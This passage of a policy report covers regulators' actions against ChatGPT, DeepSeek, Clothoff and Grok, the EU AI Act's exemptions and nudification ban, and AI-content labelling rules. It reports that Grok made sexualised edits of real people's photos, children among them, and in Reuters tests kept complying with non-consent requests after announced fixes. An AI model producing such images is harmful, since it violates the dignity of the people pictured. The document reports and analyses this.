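OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5 and offered to cooperate. On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It said it would suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven, due by April 30. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on April 28. The outcomes below come mainly from OpenAI's letters and the Garante's replies.

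| Condition | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | April 30 | Met |
| Let non-users object to that use | April 30 | Met, with an online form |
| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | April 30 | Partly met: deletion on request, correction still under study |
| Show the privacy notice before sign-up and to existing users | April 30 | Met |
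| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training | April 30 | Met: OpenAI chose "legitimate interest" |
| Let users object to training on their chats | April 30 | Met, with an online form |
| Exclude minors according to the age they declare | April 30 | Loosened: users aged 13 to 17 could enter by confirming parental consent |
| Verify ages | Plan by May 31, start by September 30 | Delayed: still changing the methods after a trial |
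| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | May 15 | Not met |

"Legitimate interest" lets a company use personal data without asking for consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. People can object, which is why the Garante also asked for the forms. OpenAI offered the form for opting out of training to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Italian order therefore also changed the service in countries that had not blocked it.

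OpenAI's age gate was weaker than the one the Garante had described. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) said new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI instead asked for a date of birth and turned away only those under 13. A 12-year-old could get in by typing a different year, and a 15-year-old only had to tick a box for parental consent.

Proper age verification was meant to close that gap. On May 31 OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible methods, and the Garante told it to choose. On September 29, a day before the deadline, OpenAI named Yoti, a company that estimates age from a selfie or reads it from an identity document. In November OpenAI told the Garante that it had revised the methods after a short trial and added a credit-card check. OpenAI said the selfie estimate had an error of 1.79 years, which is too large to separate a 12-year-old from a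 13-year-old reliably. No one has published figures on how many children used ChatGPT in Italy before and after these changes.

The information campaign went worst. The Garante wanted messages on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data, and how to have it deleted. This mattered most for people who had never used ChatGPT, who would not see a notice on its website. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, a web page, and advertisements in two newspapers on a single day, without first agreeing any of this with the Garante. It then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante judged unlikely to reach enough people.

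ChatGPT had been back for almost three weeks when the Garante objected to the campaign. The authority had reserved the right to act again, but that would have meant cutting off nearly two million people over an advertising plan. OpenAI met most of the conditions due before the service returned, but both of those due afterward went badly. A regulator has more leverage to get a difficult change if it asks before restoring access.

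### A fine that did not survive

On November 2, 2024, nineteen months after the order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's 2023 turnover. Of that, €9 million was for the failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68 million was for the failed information campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 leak to the Garante. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

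OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the decision, including the new campaign. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and she did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one EU country answers to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no such base when Italy's Garante blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so each national authority could act alone. On February 15, 2024, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI 20 days earlier.

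The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over by then. It passed only continuing ones to Ireland, including the complaint that ChatGPT produces false information about people. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority when a company sets up a base in the EU. The opinion says such questions arise "mainly" with continuing violations, but the judge reasoned that this wording does not exclude violations that have ended. The judge therefore concluded that a case has to move if the company sets up its EU base at any point before the final decision.

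The rule gives companies certainty about which authority they face, but it also lets a company launch a product across Europe from abroad and change its regulator during an investigation. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement over product launches. The Irish authority could in principle take up the old violations. But the decision to fine OpenAI had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Unless a higher court reverses the judgment, OpenAI will not have to pay that fine.

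Even after the judgment, the GDPR lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights are at risk.

### DeepSeek and Clothoff

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days. On January 30, 2025, it barred the two Chinese companies behind the service from processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI had started talking to the Garante within days, but DeepSeek's position left nothing to negotiate, and the ban was still in force in March 2026.

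A company that rejects the regulator's authority has little reason to withdraw its service from the country. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but existing copies stayed on people's phones, as they did when Apple removed apps in China.

In 2025 the Garante also issued a provisional order against the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The EU has since banned such apps. The Garante warned users that making deepfakes with Grok, ChatGPT or Clothoff could break the law, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The Garante did not restrict Grok itself.

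### What the block cost Italian programmers

Because the ChatGPT order came without notice and affected only one country, economists could treat it as an experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. If, for example, output fell by 55% in Italy and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of 50 percentage points.

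A study of Italy's ChatGPT block found that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That is a loss of about one day's work, which is modest over four weeks but large for a measure meant to protect people's data. The study also compared daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble Italy before the block. It found that interest in tools for getting around blocks rose significantly, and concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time in doing so.

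A 50% fall is hard to believe as an average effect of losing ChatGPT. It had been available for only four months, and many of the programmers in the sample probably did not depend on it. The study had data on which country people worked in but not on whether they had used ChatGPT. Public activity on GitHub also misses much of what programmers do. The recovery is consistent with people getting around the block, but some may have gone back to older methods, and searches for tools to bypass the block do not prove that anyone used them.

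*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same authors, covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Together, the two papers support the claim that the block briefly disrupted some people's work, but they don't support any single figure for how large the disruption was. Neither measures the block's effect on privacy.

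### Grok and pictures of real people

Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, and also has its own app and website. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to edit photographs other people had posted to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok often produced the images, which appeared publicly under the original posts. Most of the victims had not asked Grok for anything, whereas the people at risk in the ChatGPT case included the chatbot's own users.

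Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January 2026 demanding safeguards. It said the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse, which would help victims only after an image had been made. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers.

On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online platforms responsible for keeping prohibited content off their services. Malaysia restricted access the next day and said it would keep the restriction until effective safeguards were in place. The Philippines followed in mid-January.

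On January 14, X said that it had stopped the Grok account on its network from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures of real people in places where they are illegal. The blocks may have contributed to these changes, but Britain's media regulator had opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced one on January 14, so we can't tell from the timing which pressure mattered most.

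| Block | Began | Access returned | What the regulator received |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | March 31, 2023 | April 28, 2023 | Seven changes before reopening, two promised for later |
| Grok, Indonesia | January 10, 2026 | February 1, 2026 | A letter from X setting out its measures |
| Grok, Malaysia | January 11, 2026 | January 23, 2026 | Safeguards that the regulator accepted |
| Grok, Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | January 21, 2026 | A commitment to remove image-manipulation tools |

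Reuters then tested whether the changes worked. Its reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. In mid-January, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January, after X had announced its restrictions and Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, it still did so for 29 of 43 (67%).

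The reporters were in the United States and Britain. X had promised stricter limits in some countries, so users in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur may have received different results. The reporters also used the chatbot directly, while X's main change applied to Grok's replies on the social network, where Reuters found it had become more restrained. That change probably reduced public humiliation, since the pictures no longer appeared under the victim's own post, but people could still make such pictures to send privately.

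### Speed, terms and evasion

Regulators blocked Grok about two weeks after the flood of images began, whereas ChatGPT had been available for four months before the Italian order. Grok's harm was also easier to establish because anyone could see the pictures on X, while the Garante had to look into training data that OpenAI had gathered before ChatGPT's launch.

Italy's terms were clearer. It published nine conditions with dates, so outsiders can check whether each was met. The Southeast Asian regulators asked for effective safeguards but did not publish a test for them, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that could succeed. China's standard for generative AI sets thresholds of that kind. Without one, Indonesia could restore access based on a letter, while warning that it would block Grok again if the violations continued.

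Users could get around both kinds of block. OpenAI turned away visitors who appeared to be in Italy, so people there could still use ChatGPT with software that disguised their location. Indonesia and Malaysia had internet providers block Grok's own addresses, but X stayed open in both countries, and The Guardian reported that people there could still reach Grok. People who evaded the ChatGPT block mostly put their own data at risk, while a person who evaded the Grok block could still harm someone else.

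### The only quick lever?

Apart from blocking the service, a regulator has few ways to make a foreign company with no local office respond. OpenAI's managers met with the Garante within six days of its order, and most of the changes the regulator wanted were in place within a month. The fine took nineteen months and then failed. Malaysia sent formal notices before it blocked Grok and was offered a reporting button in response. Users lost fairly little in each case, because the services returned within weeks.

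The argument is weaker where the company has a local base. In August 2024 Ireland's data-protection authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and within about a month X agreed to stop permanently. After talks with the same authority, Meta paused its plans to train on European users' posts for nearly a year. Both companies had offices in Ireland and much to lose in Europe, and nobody lost access to a service in either case.

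Critics of blocks can also point out that OpenAI had begun some of the changes before the Italian order. It started work on its legal basis in January 2023, put up an opt-out form in February and founded its Irish subsidiary on March 24, six days before the order. Cross-Border Data Forum goes too far when it credits pressure from regulators with OpenAI's European base and says that none of the changes would have come voluntarily. But the order surely brought forward the notices to non-users, who had no way to press for them. The opt-out has also outlasted both the block and the fine.

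The complaint that a block punishes users carries less weight for Grok, because the people the block was meant to protect were mostly the ones in the photographs. But a national block protects them poorly, since a man in another country could still use Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photograph. Internet providers can block a website, but not a single feature within it. Only xAI could disable the editing of real people's photographs everywhere, so the blocks could help these women only as far as they persuaded the company to do it.

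## The EU AI Act and systems sold before its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was written for AI, unlike the laws that regulators used against ChatGPT and Grok. Its rules depend on how dangerous a system's uses are. Its bans cover both old and new systems, but it gives some older products extra time to comply and exempts others until their design changes. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also postponed the cut-off date for the exemption, so companies have longer to release exempt systems.

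### Which existing products the Act covers

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components of products that already need an outside body's approval, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must manage its risks, check its training data and make sure people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. Cars mostly fall outside the Act because the EU regulates them through type approval.

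The table shows how the Act, as amended, treats products that were on the market before its rules applied.

| Existing product | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Any system that breaches a ban | None | The ban applies |
| High-risk system in a listed area, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
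| High-risk system intended for public authorities | As above, depending on type | Must comply by August 2, 2030, even if unchanged |
| General-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots | August 2, 2025 | Must comply by August 2, 2027 |

The EU's own large border and migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act. Older generative AI services had four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output as AI-generated.

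The exemption for high-risk systems has no end date for a tool that only private companies use, so it is grandfathering, although the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it a "grace period". The exemption also covers the customer. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers wrote and Microsoft promoted, lists the duties that do not apply, including human oversight, registration and the fundamental rights impact assessment required of some users of high-risk systems. An employer with an exempt hiring tool must still obey privacy and discrimination law.

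The Omnibus did not change the original Act's 2030 date for public authorities, so a public employment office with an old hiring tool will have two years and eight months after the cut-off to make it comply, instead of four years.

### A later cut-off, and one sale that covers a whole model

The original Article 111 exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026. The amended article replaces that date with the day the high-risk rules start to apply, which has been postponed. This moved the cut-off back 16 months for hiring tools and two years for AI in medical devices, although the duties for medical devices were delayed by only one year. A device first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from that August under the old text, but is now exempt until its design changes.

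The Omnibus also settled that the exemption applies to a whole product line rather than to each copy. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on December 1, 2027, it can sell 10,000 more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk rules, provided the design stays the same. A rival that launches a similar tool two days later has to meet all of those rules.

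Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note on the proposal, called this a significant departure from how the EU treats hardware. Under ordinary EU product law, each unit must meet the rules in force when it first goes on the market, so a manufacturer can't keep making an old model of toaster under the old rules. China's draft timetable for driver assistance is also stricter, because older models still in production get only extra time to comply.

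The rule about the first unit appears only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Article 111 itself does not mention types or models. A court would probably still follow such an explicit explanation, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and CMS both read the exemption this way.

### When an update counts as a significant change

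Suppose that in March 2026 a company sells a retailer a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and then updates it every month. The tool is high-risk because it ranks candidates, whereas one that only files CVs in a searchable database may not be. Only changes made from the cut-off date, December 2, 2027, count. The company can therefore send out 20 monthly updates, up to November 2027, and even redesign the tool completely without losing the exemption. From the cut-off date, it has to check whether each update changes the design significantly.

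The Act does not define a significant change, but its original preamble treats the idea as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which it does define. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definition in the Act's current text. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and if it has either of these effects:

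- it affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements; or
- it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to a hiring tool much like the one above. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, considers only one of the paper's cases fairly clear. The table adapts those cases to the exempt tool, and its right-hand column gives likely arguments rather than settled law.

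| Change after December 2, 2027 | Is it significant? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video interviews | Very likely: new purpose, new data and new functions |
| The retailer uses it for all its job vacancies, not only entry-level ones | Unclear: same kind of decision, but more people and different jobs |
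| The company retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Probably not, unless results shift markedly between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the bar for the shortlist | Unclear: no new code, but different people get interviews |
| The company replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | Unclear, but the case for "yes" is strong if accuracy changes a lot |

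The definition fits exempt tools badly because it compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, which an exempt tool may never have had. CERRE points out the same gap for general-purpose chatbots. A provider that complies with the Act can describe future retraining in its assessment, and changes within that plan do not count as substantial. A company with an exempt tool has no such plan. Read literally, the definition would make its every update unforeseen, leaving only the question of whether the update affected compliance. But an update can't affect the compliance of a tool that never met the requirements, so the company could argue that only a new purpose counts. Neither reading makes much sense, and regulators will probably have to compare the tool's risks before and after the change.

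They will also have to decide which earlier version to use for the comparison. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 27 of every 100 women in December 2027, and each monthly retraining lowers the women's figure by half a point. No single update looks significant, but after a year the tool shortlists only 21 of every 100 women. The tool would stay exempt if each version were compared with the previous month's, but it might not if compared with the version on the market at the cut-off. The preamble supports using the cut-off version, because it makes the exemption last as long as the design "remains unchanged". However, a company could reply that retraining changes a tool's behaviour but not its design.

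If a change is significant, the provider has to meet all the high-risk requirements and complete a conformity assessment. If the retailer makes the change itself, it becomes the provider and takes on those duties. The original company must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still listed them as forthcoming. CERRE suggested that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on software in medical devices already does.

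### Escape route or legal certainty

Critics including Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, argue that the delay and the exemption together let systems escape the Act indefinitely. The law does allow this, since a private company's hiring tool could still be exempt in 2040 if its design had not changed significantly. The delay also gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027. CMS calls the rule on the first unit a "strategically valuable opportunity" to gain time for expansion, but warns companies not to put off their preparations.

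How strictly regulators define a significant change will determine whether many systems stay exempt for long. Hiring tools built on language models become outdated quickly, and customers are unlikely to want the 2027 version in 2032. If replacing the underlying model counts as significant, most companies will have to choose within a few years between an outdated product and full compliance. If it doesn't count, the critics would be right in practice as well as in law, because a company could replace nearly everything inside the tool and keep the exemption.

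A strict definition has a drawback too, because it gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, as the exemption for American power stations did. If compliance cost €200,000 and a better model would earn an extra €50,000 a year, the company would need four years to recover the cost and might well keep the old model. It might also forgo a fix that made the tool fairer to women, since CERRE thinks changes to training and safeguards could affect compliance.

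Draft Commission guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may offer a way round this problem. According to CERRE, the guidance treats a software update as substantial, rather than routine, if it brings new or greater risks. If regulators applied that test to the hiring tool, it would keep its exemption after a fix that only reduced bias, but could lose it after the retraining that gradually pushed women off the shortlist.

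Defenders of the Omnibus point to missing technical standards and the need for legal certainty. Standards turn general requirements, such as adequate accuracy, into specific methods and tests. They were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. The Commission first proposed to begin the countdown to the deadlines only once the standards and other support were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around. ITPro reported that industry figures welcomed the new timetable.

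These are good reasons to postpone the rules for new systems, but they don't explain a permanent exemption for old ones. Once the standards exist, a company can test an old tool against them too. Some requirements would be hard to meet afterwards, especially those on how the company collected and checked its training data, because the records may no longer exist. But the Act still requires providers to comply by 2030 if their customers are public authorities. The EU could have set a similar final date for all providers without breaching its limits on retroactive rules.

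The argument from certainty is also weaker for companies that prepared early. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, so a company that had already paid to meet that deadline had spent money that a slower competitor could save.

### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus also added a ban that took effect much sooner, on December 2, 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission announced the start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers had a little over four months from the law's publication to prepare, with no extra time for systems already on sale.

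A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system made to produce the banned images, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result of the system's design and it has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent them. Those steps can include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that people report. Kitson (2026) summarises the rule in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* as barring systems without adequate safeguards from the EU market. For a general image generator, the ban therefore works like a mandatory retrofit, because the provider can keep the product running if it adds safeguards.

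The ban probably applies to an old app that is still taking customers. Its maker might argue that it placed the app on the market before the ban, since the Act defines "placing on the market" as a product's first supply. But the ban also covers use, and under Article 111 the exemption for older systems does not affect the Act's bans.

The ban does not cover pictures that leave a person partly undressed without showing intimate parts, which would exclude many of the bikini images that Grok made in early 2026. Safeguards must be in line with the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the risk, but the law sets no pass mark, unlike China's standard for chatbots. The ban on use also does not apply to people acting privately. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph does not breach the AI Act, but may commit a crime under national law.

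The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X falls into both groups. National authorities deal with most other apps. If they suspect a problem with a system the AI Office oversees, they can ask the office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

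The AI Office can demand documents, inspect a company's premises in the EU and order access to its system. It can accept a company's promises and make them legally binding, which the Southeast Asian regulators did not do when they restored access to Grok. It can also have a system withdrawn or recalled. Unlike an American vehicle recall, a recall under the AI Act requires the provider to take the system back or disable it. Fines for breaching the ban reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys, which would be up to €500,000 a day for a company with €3.65 billion in annual sales.

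These powers work best against companies with staff and income in Europe. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), an audit by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues published two months before the ban, most of the harm takes place on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women members. The 50 include members linked through traces such as search results for pages that no longer exist. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images still online. Another 22 had their names or portraits on "gateway" pages that linked to nudification tools.

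A gateway page may not be an AI system, so the ban could miss it. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to cover these pages and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They would also require app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve. This would help with offshore operators like the company behind Clothoff, which could ignore a European fine more easily than it could replace its payment provider.

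National enforcement may also start slowly, since delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Repeating the search for members of parliament in a year, and counting live images separately from old search results, would give a rough comparison.

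### The Commission's powers over existing models

Under separate rules, providers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers have two extra years to bring models released before then into compliance, an extension the Omnibus left in place.

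Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it has been able to do so since August 2, 2026. It can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

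A company that released a model in 2024 does not have to meet the documentation duties until August 2027, so the Commission could hardly fine it for lacking the documents before then. It is less clear whether the Commission could already order the company to reduce a systemic risk, because the company's own duty to manage such risks has not yet begun. The answer affects few users of the leading chatbots, since developers have replaced most of the models from that period. It matters more for older models inside other companies' products and for models that people have downloaded. The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing a downloadable model, but the copies on users' computers would keep working.

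The transition period for models ends in August 2027, after which developers cannot stay exempt by leaving an old model unchanged. The rules for models also affect some exempt products indirectly. If the hiring company replaces its tool's language model in 2028, the new model's developer will have to comply with the Act even if the tool remains exempt.

The Commission can act before 2027 when an older model is used to make sexual images. If a company runs an image generator on its own 2024 model without adequate safeguards, the AI Office can enforce the nudification ban against the company now.

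## Labels on AI-generated content: refitting services already running

China and the European Union require both new and existing AI services to label the text, images, audio and video they generate, whereas the AI Act exempts many older high-risk systems. China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025, and the EU's have covered older services since December 2, 2026. Popular generators now put hidden labels in most of their images and videos. But in a study of four social networks in August 2026, two-thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects had no AI label from the platform.

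### Visible and hidden labels

A visible label, such as a line of text in the corner of a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording, tells people that AI made something. A hidden label gives software the same information, usually as metadata or a watermark.

Metadata is text stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date and time a camera records. An AI generator can write its own name there, but anyone can edit the text. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the generator therefore adds a cryptographic signature, which lets a platform check who wrote the metadata and whether anyone has altered it. The signature doesn't help if the metadata is lost, as it is in a screenshot, which copies only the picture.

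A watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture itself, too small for people to notice. In a simplified scheme, the generator sets 100 details of an image, each to one of two equally likely states, so an ordinary photograph matches about 50 of them by chance. If the detector requires 75 matches, it wrongly flags fewer than one ordinary photograph in a million. It still detects a marked image if compression reverses 20 of the details, but misses it if compression reverses 40, leaving 60 matches. The platform could lower the threshold to 60, but the detector would then wrongly flag nearly 3% of ordinary photographs.

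When somebody uploads a picture, a platform can check it in this order:

1. Read the metadata for a statement that AI made the picture.
2. Verify the signature, if the statement has one.
3. Run a detector for each watermark it can read. Some companies keep their detectors private.
4. Compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the picture, and look for it in a database of codes from generators.
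5. If it finds nothing, use a classifier, which is software that guesses from the picture's appearance.

Few platforms say they do all of this. TikTok lists only C2PA metadata and its own AI effects as methods, and X lists none. Classifiers also make mistakes, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when a platform labels human-made work as AI.

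### China's rules for generators, platforms and app stores

AI copies of real people had become a public nuisance in China by 2025. Videos that used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

China's 2023 rules on deep synthesis already required service providers to label the content they generate. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) specify how they must do so and add duties for others.

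| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Generator | Add a visible label where output could mislead people, including on downloaded files; add a hidden label to the metadata |
| Platform | Check uploads for labels and tell viewers what it finds |
| App store | Ask whether an app under review offers generative AI, and check its labelling |
| User | Declare AI-generated posts; never maliciously remove or hide a label |

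Platforms must label posts according to the evidence that AI made them. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform states that the post is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that the post is AI-generated, the platform says it may be. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says it suspects the post is AI-generated. In all three cases the platform also adds its name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the next platform may find a label even if the generator left none.

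The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the placement, colour and clarity of visible labels, according to SESEC. It also specifies metadata fields for the provider's code, a content number and the time of generation, according to *AI Identity* (2026). A user can ask for a file without the visible label, such as a picture for a brochure. The provider must first explain the user's own labelling duties, and must keep a record for at least six months.

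The government published the measures on March 14, 2025, and gave all services the same 171 days to comply. Existing chatbots had only about a month's notice of the 2023 filing requirement. The Star reported that the internet regulator used its spring 2025 enforcement campaign to speed up labelling before it became compulsory.

App stores must check labelling when they review an app, but many apps had passed review before the rule existed. By September 2026 the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had begun rechecking apps they already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

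### Removals without a compliance rate

In February 2026, the regulator disclosed its first major enforcement action under the rules, an order for platforms including Weibo and Douyin to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). The order mostly affected the people who posted the material.

In April the regulator punished three services with measures that included inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) identifies the services as the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website. So at least three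 services still fell short nearly eight months after the deadline.

By September 2026 a wider campaign had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Because the campaign also covered rumours, impersonation and violent content, these totals are weak evidence about labelling. The share of AI-generated posts that carry a label would be more useful, like the compliance rate for ride-hailing orders, but the regulator has not released that figure.

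### Four extra months in the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Unlike the Chinese rule, it requires only a hidden label from providers. The label must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Only people and companies that use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. The Act does not oblige platforms to check for labels, but the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the steps very large platforms can take to reduce risks.

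The duty to mark AI-generated content began on August 2, 2026. The Commission had proposed six extra months for systems already on the market, but the final text gives them until December 2, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke. An older generator must comply by then even if its design never changes. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The extra time was useful mainly because practical guidance came late. On June 10, 2026, the Commission published its code of practice, 53 days before the duty began. Older services had 175 days from that date, almost the same as in China. The code covers signed metadata, watermarks and ways of detecting them, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final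 Code of Practice*, 2026).

Text will probably be the hardest kind of output to mark. Copying a paragraph into another document removes its metadata, and a person may rewrite half of what the chatbot wrote. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), which examines AI-assisted fact-checking, argues that tracking the source of each part of a text is not feasible when editors and a model revise it repeatedly.

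### Which generators marked their images

The best baseline is *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025), in which Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty applied. They made at least two images with each, one of "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, known watermarks and fingerprints, and read the companies' documentation.

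| Type of service | Tested | With a hidden label |
|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App using another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and demos on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't disclose its model | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Even this overstates protection, because five of the 19 marked only some of their images and six relied on metadata alone. However, the researchers could have missed watermarks that companies had not disclosed. Only nine services used visible labels, and five of those let users remove them, three for a fee.

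The main weakness was among small apps. A company that marks images in its own product doesn't necessarily mark those it generates for other companies' apps, and the AI Act places the duty on the provider of the finished system, not the model's developer. But most of the apps that named a model used one from a few developers, such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. A robust watermark built into those developers' models would reach many small apps.

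### What happens after upload

A hidden label helps viewers only if a platform reads it. On September 21, 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Fifteen carried a hidden label that free tools could detect. The researchers uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for labels 24 hours later.

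| Platform | Uploads | Labelled automatically |
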